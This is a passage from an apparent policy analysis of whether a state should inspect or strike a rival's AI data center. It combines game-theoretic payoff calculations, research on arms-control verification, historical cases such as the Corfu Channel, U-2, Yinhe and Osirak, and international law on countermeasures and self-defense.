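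At a lower *p*, A should compare inspecting with waiting instead, because striking beats waiting only when *p* is above *C*/*L*, or 20 percent, the same threshold as in the restraint game. Below that, an inspection is worthwhile if it costs less than *p*(*L* − *C*). With the 5 percent prior that A held before the alarm, the limit is 8, so the agreed inspection would just break even, while the intrusion and the forced entry would cost too much.

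These results assume that inspections never make mistakes. Suppose an inspection catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 10 percent of innocent sites, the error rates used earlier for A's intelligence agencies. The value of inspecting drops from 48 − *K* to 35.6 − *K*, because A misses some guilty sites and strikes some innocent ones. Inspection then beats an immediate strike only if *K* is below 15.6.

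Delay makes inspection less valuable to A. If a guilty B has a one-in-four chance of finishing its model before the inspectors report, A loses a quarter of the benefit of catching it, and inspection is worth only 26 − *K*.

| A's choice | *K* | Value if inspection is perfect and instant | Value with errors | Value with errors and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | none | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Quiet intrusion | 15 | 33 | 20.6 | 11 |
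| Forced entry | 35 | 13 | 0.6 | −9 |
| Agreed inspection | 8 | 40 | 27.6 | 18 |

If the inspectors are slow and no more accurate than spies, even the agreed inspection is slightly worse than striking. But consent should make them more accurate, since they can use instruments inside the site. If they matched the error rates that Kimpson and colleagues found in their simulated power meter, the agreed inspection would be worth 26 even with the delay. That applies only if B has promised not to train models there at all, because the meter detects any training run, dangerous or not. Agreeing on procedures in advance would also help by shortening the wait.

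The time available to A may shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the later the follower starts cheating, the faster it can catch up. It would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years in. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when the leader has less time to respond.

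After month 18.9 in Gan's example, that monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. The problem is worse between closer rivals. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The payoffs are assumptions, as in the calculation above, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact months.

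Inspections can also have benefits that the calculation leaves out, because the only benefit of a clean result it includes is avoiding a strike. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), reliable proof that a rival cannot deploy AGI for a long time also removes the leader's reason to rush, so the leader can spend that time on safety. B would then have another reason to prove its innocence, besides avoiding an attack.

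### Why the access that reassures A can endanger B

Rivals seldom agree to inspections, despite the value of consent. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is what inspectors learn beyond whether a state is complying. In their model, B can arm in secret and chooses whether to let its rival A monitor it. If B refuses, A has only its own intelligence to rely on. Monitoring makes A more likely to catch cheating, but may also reveal things that would help A in a war.

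A deal has to give A enough transparency to deter B from cheating. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, B keeps to the deal when

(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds, after which everyone knows about it, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. A can offer these savings to B as a reward and withdraw them if B cheats. *G* is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished by A, and *k* is the cost of trying to arm. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

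If λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1, the expected gain from cheating is 4, and the deal holds only if A detects at least a third of unsuccessful attempts. If A's satellites and spies detect only a fifth, B has to let inspectors in for the deal to hold.

The deal also has to leave B secure. If the inspectors learn enough to improve A's prospects in a war, A may do better by breaking the deal and using what it learned. B can foresee this, so it keeps the inspectors out. Sometimes any inspection that reveals enough for A also reveals too much for B to be safe. Then they cannot make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

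Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and throughout the Cold War. Those three contests account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In their account, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it, not because it had weapons to hide.

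The same thing could happen at a data center. An inspector who goes in to count chips will also see where the transformers, cooling plant and network switches are, and which of them have no backup. That knowledge makes an attack easier and so lowers *C* in the strike calculation. If *C* falls from 40 to 25, A needs only a 12.5 percent chance of being right, instead of 20 percent, to prefer striking to doing nothing. By consenting to inspection, B might therefore reduce the cost of attack as well as the cost of inspection.

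For this reason, a refusal is only weak evidence of guilt. If guilty states always refused an inspection and innocent ones refused 60 percent of the time, a refusal would raise A's suspicion from 30 percent to only 42 percent.

### Why AI is a hard case

This trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect the prospects for cooperation. In their later chapter on AI, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they focus on how easily an outsider can tell civilian uses from military ones and how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

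AI does badly on both. Its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, so inspectors have to look closely. Because AI is used almost everywhere, they would also see other things, including trade secrets and military plans. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear power avoids it because an inspector at a reactor learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI models are fundamentally flawed.

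That conclusion is too broad if it covers every kind of AI agreement. Vaynman and Volpe are considering inspections that would probably require access to algorithms and training data. A limit on the size of training runs could require much less access. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the same book, suggests accounting for how a country's computing power is used until the unexplained share is acceptably small. That would still reveal some secrets, but A would not need to read B's code.

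Governments can also make a technology easier to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe note that the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s, both countries had put their missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. B could keep its largest civilian training runs in buildings that do no military work, so inspectors would come across fewer secrets. This would be expensive, and B would give up some of the flexibility that makes large data centers useful.

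### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that better sensors and analysis can ease the trade-off, by letting A learn more from less access, but can also worsen it. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it.

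The software that detects an undeclared run can also extract secrets from apparently harmless records. Regular reports of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages could show how reliable a country's computers are. A could also store the data and analyze it again several years later with much better AI, so B has to decide what to disclose without knowing what future systems could infer from it.

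Daley describes a feedback loop in which B restricts the data because it fears what A might infer. A is then less sure that B is complying, and opponents of the deal within A use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. To meet that standard, A asks for more intrusive access, which makes B more afraid of spying. How much uncertainty to accept is a political decision at every stage, as it was in 1963, when Washington and Moscow could not agree on the number of test ban inspections.

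This mechanism is plausible, but Daley does not estimate its strength. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises the chance of detecting a violation and also increases what A learns by accident. Better analysis makes agreement harder only if the second effect outweighs the first. The balance probably depends on the instrument. A meter that reports only whether a site is training a model reveals some of B's schedule, whereas full network logs could reveal most of how B's laboratory works.

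Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that B can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants both sides to test possible evasions together before their negotiating positions become fixed. He expects these measures to slow the loop but not stop it, and says that whether filtering can work against a determined state is a matter of conjecture.

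Domestic politics need not always hinder arms control. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leadership, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary. A and B may therefore find chances to agree that a model of their payoffs or a test of their sensors would not predict.

### Where the payoffs come from

The payoffs in all of these models are the modeler's assumptions, and they largely determine the results. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single round between the United States and China in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Allowing preemptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Adding the shared risk that AI causes a catastrophe could make cooperation possible again. *Are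 we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives two states a choice between racing and pausing, and calculates how high the costs must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. A government can use both papers to work out what follows from its view of the dangers, but not to check whether that view is correct.

The strike calculation is just as sensitive. With *L* at 200, A needs a 20 percent chance of being right before a strike is better than doing nothing. If A's leaders think a rival's AGI would be five times as bad and set *L* at 1,000, they need only 4 percent, so they would prefer to strike on the original 5 percent prior, without any alarm. If they also expect the strike to start a much larger war and raise *C* to 400, the threshold rises to 40 percent and the alarm is no longer enough to justify a strike. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, *L* is smaller than many people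 fear and *C* is very large, and both are reasons not to strike.

Even *p* is uncertain. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

The models also assume that both governments calculate correctly. Mueller observes that major wars typically result in large part from poor decisions by clever leaders who had reasonably good information. A government under pressure might misjudge what its rival wants, or never write down its estimates. For *K*, at least, some evidence exists outside the models, because states have intruded on one another's sensitive sites before and their rivals had to decide how to respond.

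## Inspections without consent in history and in law

Governments that inspected a rival without its consent have faced very different consequences. Britain lost part of a court case over a search it carried out in 1946. In 1960 a failed American spy flight over the Soviet Union led to the collapse of a summit meeting. In 1993 the United States pressed China into allowing a search of a ship, found nothing, and gave China an argument it was still using years later. Yet the Soviet Union came to tolerate American spy satellites, and in 1972 it promised not to interfere with them. These cases offer some evidence about *K*, the loss a state suffers by inspecting before it decides whether to attack.

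### The Corfu Channel, 1946

On October 22, 1946, four British warships entered the North Corfu Channel, a strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu that minesweepers had cleared. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine, and another destroyer, *Volage*, hit a second one while towing *Saumarez*. The explosions killed 44 men and injured 42. Albanian guns had fired on British ships there in May, and Britain suspected that Albania had laid the mines or knew who had.

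Britain decided to sweep the channel again and collect the mines as evidence before anybody could remove them. It told Albania about the plan, and Albania refused to allow a sweep inside its waters. An international mine clearance board supported the sweep only if Albania agreed. The day before the operation, Albania said it did not mind Britain sweeping the shipping channel, but it wanted a joint commission to decide first where the channel ran.

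Britain did not wait and carried out the operation in Albanian waters on November 12 and 13, while an aircraft carrier and several cruisers stood by farther out. A French naval officer observed the second day. The minesweepers cut 22 moored mines, which naval experts later confirmed were recently laid.

Albania protested, and the UN Security Council recommended that the two governments take their dispute to court. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice held, by eleven votes to five, that Albania was responsible for the explosions, although nobody had proved who laid the mines. It also held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty.

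To justify the sweep, British lawyers had argued that a state may intervene on another's territory to secure evidence for an international tribunal, especially when the culprits might destroy that evidence. The Court regarded this supposed right as "the manifestation of a policy of force". It said that only the most powerful states could use such a right, and that it could easily corrupt international justice. The lawyers also defended the sweep as self-help. The Court replied that respect for territorial sovereignty is an essential foundation of relations between independent states. It treated Albania's failure to do its duty after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance, but not as an excuse.

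The judgment had limited consequences for Britain. The Court ordered no payment for the illegal sweep, and considered its declaration that the sweep was illegal sufficient satisfaction for Albania. It did not object to the size of the naval escort, because the commander had kept his ships away from the coast. It also used the mines from the sweep as evidence against Albania. A state tempted to copy Britain could conclude that illegally gathered evidence may still win its case, and that it would receive only a reprimand for gathering it.

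That would be a risky conclusion to draw about a data center. Albania was a small country facing the Royal Navy, and it had already offered to discuss terms, whereas a major power could respond with much more than a lawsuit.

The Court found, however, by fourteen votes to two, that the original voyage on October 22 had not violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Britain had sent the warships partly to test Albania's reaction, with their crews ready to fire. Britain already had a right to use the strait, so its motive did not make the voyage illegal. Britain also refused the Court's request for the ships' secret orders, citing naval secrecy, and the Court did not treat the refusal as proof of guilt. State A should be equally careful about what it infers if B keeps inspectors out.

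### The U-2 flights and the Open Skies offer

In the early 1950s the Soviet Union concealed its bombers, missiles and nuclear weapons plants so well that American officials feared a surprise attack. The US Air Force believed that Moscow had almost 100 Bisons, a new heavy bomber. According to the CIA's own history, *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* (Pedlow and Welzenbach 1998), President Dwight Eisenhower chose to photograph Soviet territory with the U-2, a fragile jet that could fly above 65,000 feet, beyond the reach of Soviet fighters. The CIA flew it with civilian pilots because Eisenhower and his scientific advisers feared that losing a military plane deep inside the Soviet Union could lead to war.

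At Geneva in 1955, Eisenhower also sought consent by proposing "Open Skies", under which each country could fly over the other to inspect nuclear facilities and launchpads. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. Eisenhower later said that without such an agreement the spy flights were necessary for national defense, according to the State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*. He had approved the U-2 in late 1954, before he made the offer, which somewhat weakens this justification, but Khrushchev's refusal did remove the option of agreed flights.

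U-2s crossed the Soviet Union five times between July 4 and July 10, 1956. They photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them. The White House used this evidence to refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52 bombers, so flights made without Soviet consent helped restrain American spending on weapons. Because the flights were secret, the evidence was hard to use in public. When the CIA lowered its estimates of Soviet bomber strength, some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the change to save money, and nobody could show them the photographs.

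Soviet radar detected the planes, and fighters tried and failed to reach them. On July 10 Moscow protested that a twin-engine American bomber had crossed its territory to gather intelligence. Although Moscow misidentified the aircraft, it was right about the purpose. This is modest evidence that a target won't mistake an inspection for an attack, but Moscow made the protest after the planes had left without dropping anything.

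Eisenhower suspended the flights that evening. A few days later he remarked that if the Soviets had done the same to the United States, "the reaction would be drastic". He later allowed occasional flights, checking the routes himself and sometimes crossing out a leg. He worried, among other things, that Moscow would respond by closing off access to Berlin. State Department historians think the Soviets had little reason to raise the matter publicly while they lacked proof and could not shoot the planes down. For almost four years, the United States faced few consequences for the flights, partly because publicity would have embarrassed the Soviets.

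On May 1, 1960, a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane near Sverdlovsk. Its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, parachuted out and was captured. American officials assumed that he was dead and claimed that a weather plane had strayed across the border. Khrushchev announced the crash on May 5 but waited two more days to reveal that he had the pilot. He later wrote that he had wanted the Americans to keep repeating their story. On May 11 Eisenhower took responsibility for the flight.

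Five days later the leaders met in Paris to discuss Germany and arms control. Khrushchev demanded an apology, Eisenhower refused, and the summit collapsed. The two official American accounts disagree about whether Eisenhower planned to continue the flights. State Department historians write that he did. Pedlow and Welzenbach, who had full access to CIA records, write that on May 7 he approved a recommendation to end provocative intelligence operations against the Soviet Union, and that he told Khrushchev in Paris that the flights would not resume. If they are right, Eisenhower had agreed to stop the flights, and the summit failed over the apology.

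The United States also lost U-2 bases. Operations from Turkey ended, and in July Japan asked the Americans to remove their U-2s. A Soviet court sentenced Powers to ten years. But Moscow did not attack the bases, and in 1962 the two countries exchanged Powers for a Soviet spy, Rudolf Abel. Eisenhower's decision to stop the flights helped contain the dispute. The decision soon became easier to sustain because the first successful American photographic satellite flew in August 1960.

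### How satellite observation became acceptable

The United States remained just as suspicious of Soviet weapons after satellites replaced the U-2, but satellites carried no pilot for the Soviets to capture and put on trial. At the Paris summit, French President Charles de Gaulle told Khrushchev that he was making too much of the U-2, since Soviet satellites crossed France every day without permission. Khrushchev replied that he was concerned only about things with a man in them, and Eisenhower wrote down "most interesting", according to War on the Rocks.

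But Khrushchev's remark did not amount to consent. Hand, the Pentagon's representative at UN talks on space law, described the dispute in *Fall 1965 Meeting of the Legal Subcommittee* (1965). In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a declaration that collecting intelligence by satellite was incompatible with humanity's aims in space. It dropped that language in 1963 so that the General Assembly could adopt a unanimous compromise on the use of space. Soviet-bloc delegates then revived the objection in talks about rescuing astronauts and returning spacecraft. They wanted to limit the duty of return to missions that complied with the declaration, and Hungary argued that an astronaut on any other mission was no better than a soldier or a spy. Hand feared that the UN might still vote to ban observation satellites.

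A government that can check a limit on missiles with its own satellites has less need to send inspectors. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* quotes a 1968 American intelligence report that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. Analysts could state this because they were confident that satellite images would have shown any new complexes.

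The Soviet Union probably grew more tolerant of satellite reconnaissance because it had satellites of its own. *In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies of Soviet Spysat Images* (Aftergood, 2015) describes a CIA memo suggesting that Soviet satellites were already taking photographs by July 1963. In arms control talks in 1970, American negotiators noticed that the Soviets wanted to protect their satellites. Either side would have had to give up its own satellite photography to stop the other's.

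Their 1972 agreements turned this tolerance into a rule. Garwin and Sagdeev, in *Verification of Compliance with the ABM Treaty*, credit the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's ban on interfering with national technical means with setting the precedent. Drafters of AI agreements have since borrowed it. An interim agreement on offensive missiles contained the same ban (reprinted in Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Both agreements also prohibited deliberate concealment, but neither required a country to change its current construction practices. If an AI agreement made a similar exception for data centers, B could not camouflage them against A's satellites, but it could keep building ordinary windowless halls, which already hide what A most wants to see.

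Secrecy helped both governments accept the arrangement. The vague phrase "national technical means" let them rely on satellites without discussing them. In 1969 NASA proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite system for checking arms agreements, but other officials did not take up the idea.

Even protected satellites could not verify every limit. American officials considered banning the release of several objects in space, to prevent tests of missiles with multiple warheads. But American spy satellites also released several capsules, which carried film back to Earth. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, concluded that no observable feature would reliably distinguish these releases from missile tests. A satellite watching B's data center faces the same difficulty in distinguishing permitted activity from banned activity.

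The legal protection for satellite photography did not last as long as the practice. The United States formally left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. States still photograph one another from orbit, and private researchers can now buy images of a rival's data center, as Epoch AI did for one in Hohhot.

### The *Yinhe*, 1993

In July 1993 American intelligence agencies concluded that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking two ingredients of chemical weapons to Iran. The suspicion was plausible, because in 1994 the United States sanctioned three other foreigners for supplying Chinese chemicals to Iran, according to the Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran*. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, later recalled that officials considered the information about the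 ship "solid gold", according to oral history excerpts compiled in *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst, 2018). But some officials wondered at the time whether China was setting them up.

The Americans wanted to question China without giving it time to destroy the evidence. They first asked, in general terms, whether Chinese law prohibited exports of the chemical, and raised the ship only after it had left Chinese ports. American planes and warships followed it, and diplomats tried to persuade Gulf states to let it dock for a search. Tkacik recalled talk of stopping it on the high seas. He was speaking eight years later, and some of his dates fit poorly with newspaper reports from the time. His account is therefore better evidence of what officials were thinking than of the exact order of events.

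China denied the charge and at first refused an inspection, arguing that the ship was sovereign and that China had already given its word. The refusal had some legal basis, since a merchant ship on the high seas is generally subject only to the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies. China eventually agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam, led by Saudi officials with Chinese and American delegations present. China consented under pressure, in a situation close to the one B would face if A demanded entry.

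The inspectors opened the suspect container first and found toys and ballpoint pens. They then searched the rest of the ship's cargo and found no chemicals. The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* put the number of containers at 600. Some American officials still believed that the crew had unloaded or dumped the chemicals. In a 1994 talk reported by Stanford University News Service, a former Chinese missile engineer named Hua said that the chemicals were on the original loading list but that Chinese customs had blocked their export. Tkacik never learned whether the Americans had been deceived or had been unlucky.

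Finding no chemicals on the ship did not change everyone's mind, which strong prior suspicion can explain. Suppose an official was 95 percent sure that the chemicals had left China, and thought there was a one-in-five chance that the crew would get rid of them before the search. In 100 such cases, the crew would have got rid of the chemicals in 19, and the ship would never have carried them in 5. After a perfect search that found nothing, the official would still be 79 percent sure that the chemicals had left China. B could copy a model's weights elsewhere and wipe the originals much more easily than a crew could dispose of a cargo, so finding nothing in a data center might persuade A's hawks even less.

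China, which had already accused the United States of bullying, used the result to demand a formal apology and $13 million in damages, as the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported. The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" and thanked China for its cooperation, but did not apologize. An unnamed American official argued that it didn't matter whether the chemicals were on board, because the search had shown that the United States would act. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried that the embarrassment would make officials too cautious next time.

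According to the South China Morning Post's *Washington told to learn from Yinhe*, the official Chinese magazine *Outlook* wrote soon afterwards that the case reflected a fixed hostility among some Americans, and urged Washington to treat China as a partner. In 2001 Tkacik said that Chinese officials had cited the case ever since when dismissing American intelligence about weapons sales. Popular Chinese accounts add that the United States cut off the ship's satellite navigation, and present the episode as a reason China built its own system, BeiDou. The *Los Angeles Times* did not mention any such interference at the time of the search, nor did Tkacik in his later recollections.

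The damage to the wider relationship was small. Trade kept growing, senior officials kept visiting, and relations improved somewhat in 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Saudi role probably helped, because China could open the ship without handing it over to the United States. Credibility was harder to restore. If A publicly accuses B and finds nothing, A may fail to persuade anyone about the next data center, even if it is right.

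### What four cases can tell A

| Case | Consent | What the inspecting state found | Main cost to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel | Refused, with a partial counteroffer | 22 recently laid mines | A ruling that it had broken the law |
| U-2 | Refused | No Bison bombers at nine bases | A failed summit, a captured pilot and lost bases |
| Spy satellites | None at first, then a treaty | No new intercontinental missile complexes in the year before a 1968 report | Years of objections at the UN |
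| *Yinhe* | Given under pressure | No chemicals | Lasting damage to its credibility |

Publicity and humiliation explain the strength of a state's reaction better than how much the inspecting state learned. Satellites showed the United States far more of the Soviet Union than the U-2 did, but caused a much milder dispute. Moscow put up with the U-2 for years and reacted most strongly once it had a prisoner, a wreck and an American lie to expose. China was as angry about the public accusation as about the search itself.

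If that pattern holds for AI, the consequences for A of a network intrusion might stay mild until B could prove who was responsible, and then worsen abruptly. A false cover story would probably add to them. A public demand for entry would put B's leaders under pressure from the start, whether or not they had anything to hide.

Albania was responsible for the explosions and the search of the *Yinhe* found nothing illegal, but the Albanian and Chinese governments both protested on grounds of sovereignty. A can therefore infer little about B's guilt from B's indignation.

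None of the four disputes led to war, but four well-known cases are not a representative sample, and they are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if each had carried a one-in-five risk of war, which no sensible government would accept, there would have been a 41 percent chance (0.8<sup>4</sup>) that all four ended peacefully.

The well-known cases are also a biased sample. Histories leave out intrusions that nobody discovered, which makes spying look more likely to fail than it is. They may also treat an intrusion that started a war as part of that war, which makes spying look safer. Some less famous incidents were deadlier than the U-2 affair. Pedlow and Welzenbach describe Soviet fighters shooting down an American naval patrol plane over the Baltic in April 1950 and a naval bomber near Vladivostok in 1951. Including such cases would add deaths to the record, though those attacks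 did not lead to a general war either.

The cases also differ from A's problem in ways that could raise the risk. A U-2 could not damage the bases it photographed, but an intruder in B's network could ruin a training run. Eisenhower had years to start and stop the flights, while A may have only weeks before B's model is finished. On the other hand, Moscow showed restraint when both sides had nuclear weapons, and two nuclear-armed AI rivals would have the same reason to be careful.

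### How the law applies to a data center

B's data center stands on B's territory, so the Corfu ruling applies most directly to physical entry. If A sent agents inside to copy the training logs before B could delete them, its justification would be nearly the same as Britain's argument about the mines. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument even though Britain had already lost 44 men, whereas A would have only a suspicion.

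A state can violate another's sovereignty without unlawfully intervening in its affairs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice defined unlawful intervention as coercion over matters that a state may decide for itself. Without a treaty, the choice of which AI models to train is presumably such a matter. Secretly reading a rival's files does not coerce it. Threatening the rival until it admits inspectors might, and a threat of force would also conflict with Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits threats of force as well as its use. Economic pressure is easier to defend, because the Court declined in the same case to treat American trade measures against Nicaragua as unlawful intervention.

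International law has no clear rule on peacetime spying. Almost every state punishes foreign spies under its own law while sending its own spies abroad. Some lawyers conclude that international law permits the practice, because no general treaty forbids it and governments have never behaved as though one did. Others reply that a common practice can still be illegal, and that a spy who enters another country to do secret government work violates its sovereignty. The International Court of Justice gave them some support in *Nicaragua*, when it held that American reconnaissance flights over Nicaragua had violated its sovereignty. Many lawyers take the middle view that spying is not illegal in itself but that the method used may be.

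The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of experts set out how they thought international law applies to cyber operations, takes that middle view. Most of them thought that copying data remotely does not violate sovereignty, while an operation that damages equipment or stops it from working generally does. Governments disagree more sharply. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule of sovereignty for cyberspace beyond the ban on intervention. France said in 2019 that any unauthorized penetration of its systems by a state may violate its sovereignty, and the African Union took a similarly strict position in 2024.

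If A broke into B's network and copied a job schedule, it would probably be acting lawfully in Britain's view and possibly unlawfully in France's. If the intrusion also crashed the training run, A's legal position would be much weaker, even if A had meant only to look. A lawful intrusion could still be dangerous, because B's leaders might respond to the intruder before getting legal advice.

A might claim that its inspection was a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. Under the usual conditions, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, B must have breached an obligation to A, and A's response must be proportionate and must not involve force. A should also normally call on B to comply and give notice first. If A misjudges the facts, it may itself be responsible for breaking the law.

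These conditions make countermeasures a poor legal basis for finding out whether B has done anything wrong. If no agreement limits B's training, there is no breach for A to answer. Even with an agreement, if A acts on an alarm that is right 30 percent of the time, it would usually be responsible for an illegal act of its own. Giving B notice would also defeat the purpose of a secret inspection. Britain and some other states deny that a government must always give notice before a cyber countermeasure, but their view would help A only with the timing of notice. If B caught A's agents inside the building, it could take countermeasures of its own, so an illegal inspection may give B more legal options than it gives A.

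The plea of necessity better fits A's fear that B is about to lose control of a dangerous system. Necessity can sometimes excuse a state's illegal act if the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. If A had solid evidence of such a danger, it could at least make this argument without accusing B of any breach. But in a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that fear of a possible danger was not enough. A would therefore have to establish the danger before inspecting, even though the purpose of inspecting is to establish it.

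### Whether suspicion can justify self-defense

Only self-defense or a decision of the UN Security Council could clearly make an attack on B's data center lawful without B's consent. The Security Council is unlikely to authorize one if B is China, Russia or the United States, because each can veto its decisions. A would almost certainly have to rely on self-defense.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". On the strictest reading, A must wait until an attack has begun. Supporters of this reading argue that the Charter was meant to stop states from deciding for themselves when fear justifies war. A training run is not an armed attack, so on this reading A could not claim self-defense.

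Other lawyers think A may act when an attack is imminent. They often cite the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that such an act could be justified only by a need for self-defense that left "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A could perhaps meet this test if B were about to use a finished system in an attack. A would struggle to meet it during training, when B might not have decided how to use the model or even know what the model could do.

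The broadest reading lets a state use force at its last chance to prevent an attack, even if the attack itself is not close. In 2002 the United States claimed a right to act against grave threats even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Supporters argue that waiting for a visible attack makes no sense against weapons that could destroy a country without warning. A would argue that its last chance comes before B's training run ends, because B could then copy the finished model to many sites. Critics answer that under this reading any state could bomb a rival's laboratories whenever it feared falling behind. B could even use it to justify attacking A, because A's preparations to strike would be a more immediate threat than B's training run.

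The critics have the better argument where A fears only that B will become more powerful. Growing stronger is not an attack, and B may never use the system to carry one out. A's case would be stronger if it had evidence of a specific plan, such as one to use the system to disable A's nuclear forces. Satellite images and chip counts could not supply that evidence, though a well-placed human source might.

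A would also have to prove what it suspects. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the United States argued that it had attacked Iranian oil installations in self-defense after a mine damaged one of its frigates. The Court found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the defense. Evidence about the intentions behind a secret training run would usually be weaker than evidence about an explosion that had already happened.

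A government can ignore the law if it is willing to accept the consequences. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so a dispute between them would reach the Court only if both agreed, as Britain and Albania did, or if a treaty provided for it. The law would still affect which allies supported A and what B could claim in public. Governments have acted on contested readings of the law before, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called it self-defense.

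## When states used force on disputed evidence

Israel's raid on Osirak is one of several attacks that governments launched on disputed evidence of a weapons program. The United States destroyed a Sudanese medicine factory in 1998 and invaded Iraq in 2003. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and went to war with Iran in 2026. The attackers destroyed most of their targets, but only the invasion of Iraq settled whether the suspicion was right. Investigators could then search the whole country, and they found that it was wrong.

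### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor. Iraq had wanted a different type that could make enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France refused to supply it. Iraq belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could inspect the new reactor. Israel still had good reason to worry. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, had publicly called the purchase the first real step toward an Arab atomic bomb, according to political scientist Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005).

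Experts disagreed about how much plutonium the reactor could have made in a year if Iraq had evaded inspection, and Reiter collected their estimates. An advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

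The highest estimate is eight times the lowest, for a reactor whose French designers were available to answer questions.

Reiter thinks Iraq would have struggled to cheat. French technicians worked at the site every day, and IAEA inspectors were due every two to four weeks. To get plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, and would have used so much fuel that France would have noticed and stopped deliveries. Critics, including a former IAEA official, replied that Iraq could invent excuses to keep inspectors away. It had done so for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid on the site, by saying the building was unsafe.

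On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not strike back. Twelve days later all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned the attack and said Iraq deserved redress. The UN Security Council (1981) also noted that the IAEA had found its safeguards in Iraq satisfactory so far, and that Israel had never joined the NPT. Israel refused to comply with the resolution and faced no sanctions for it.

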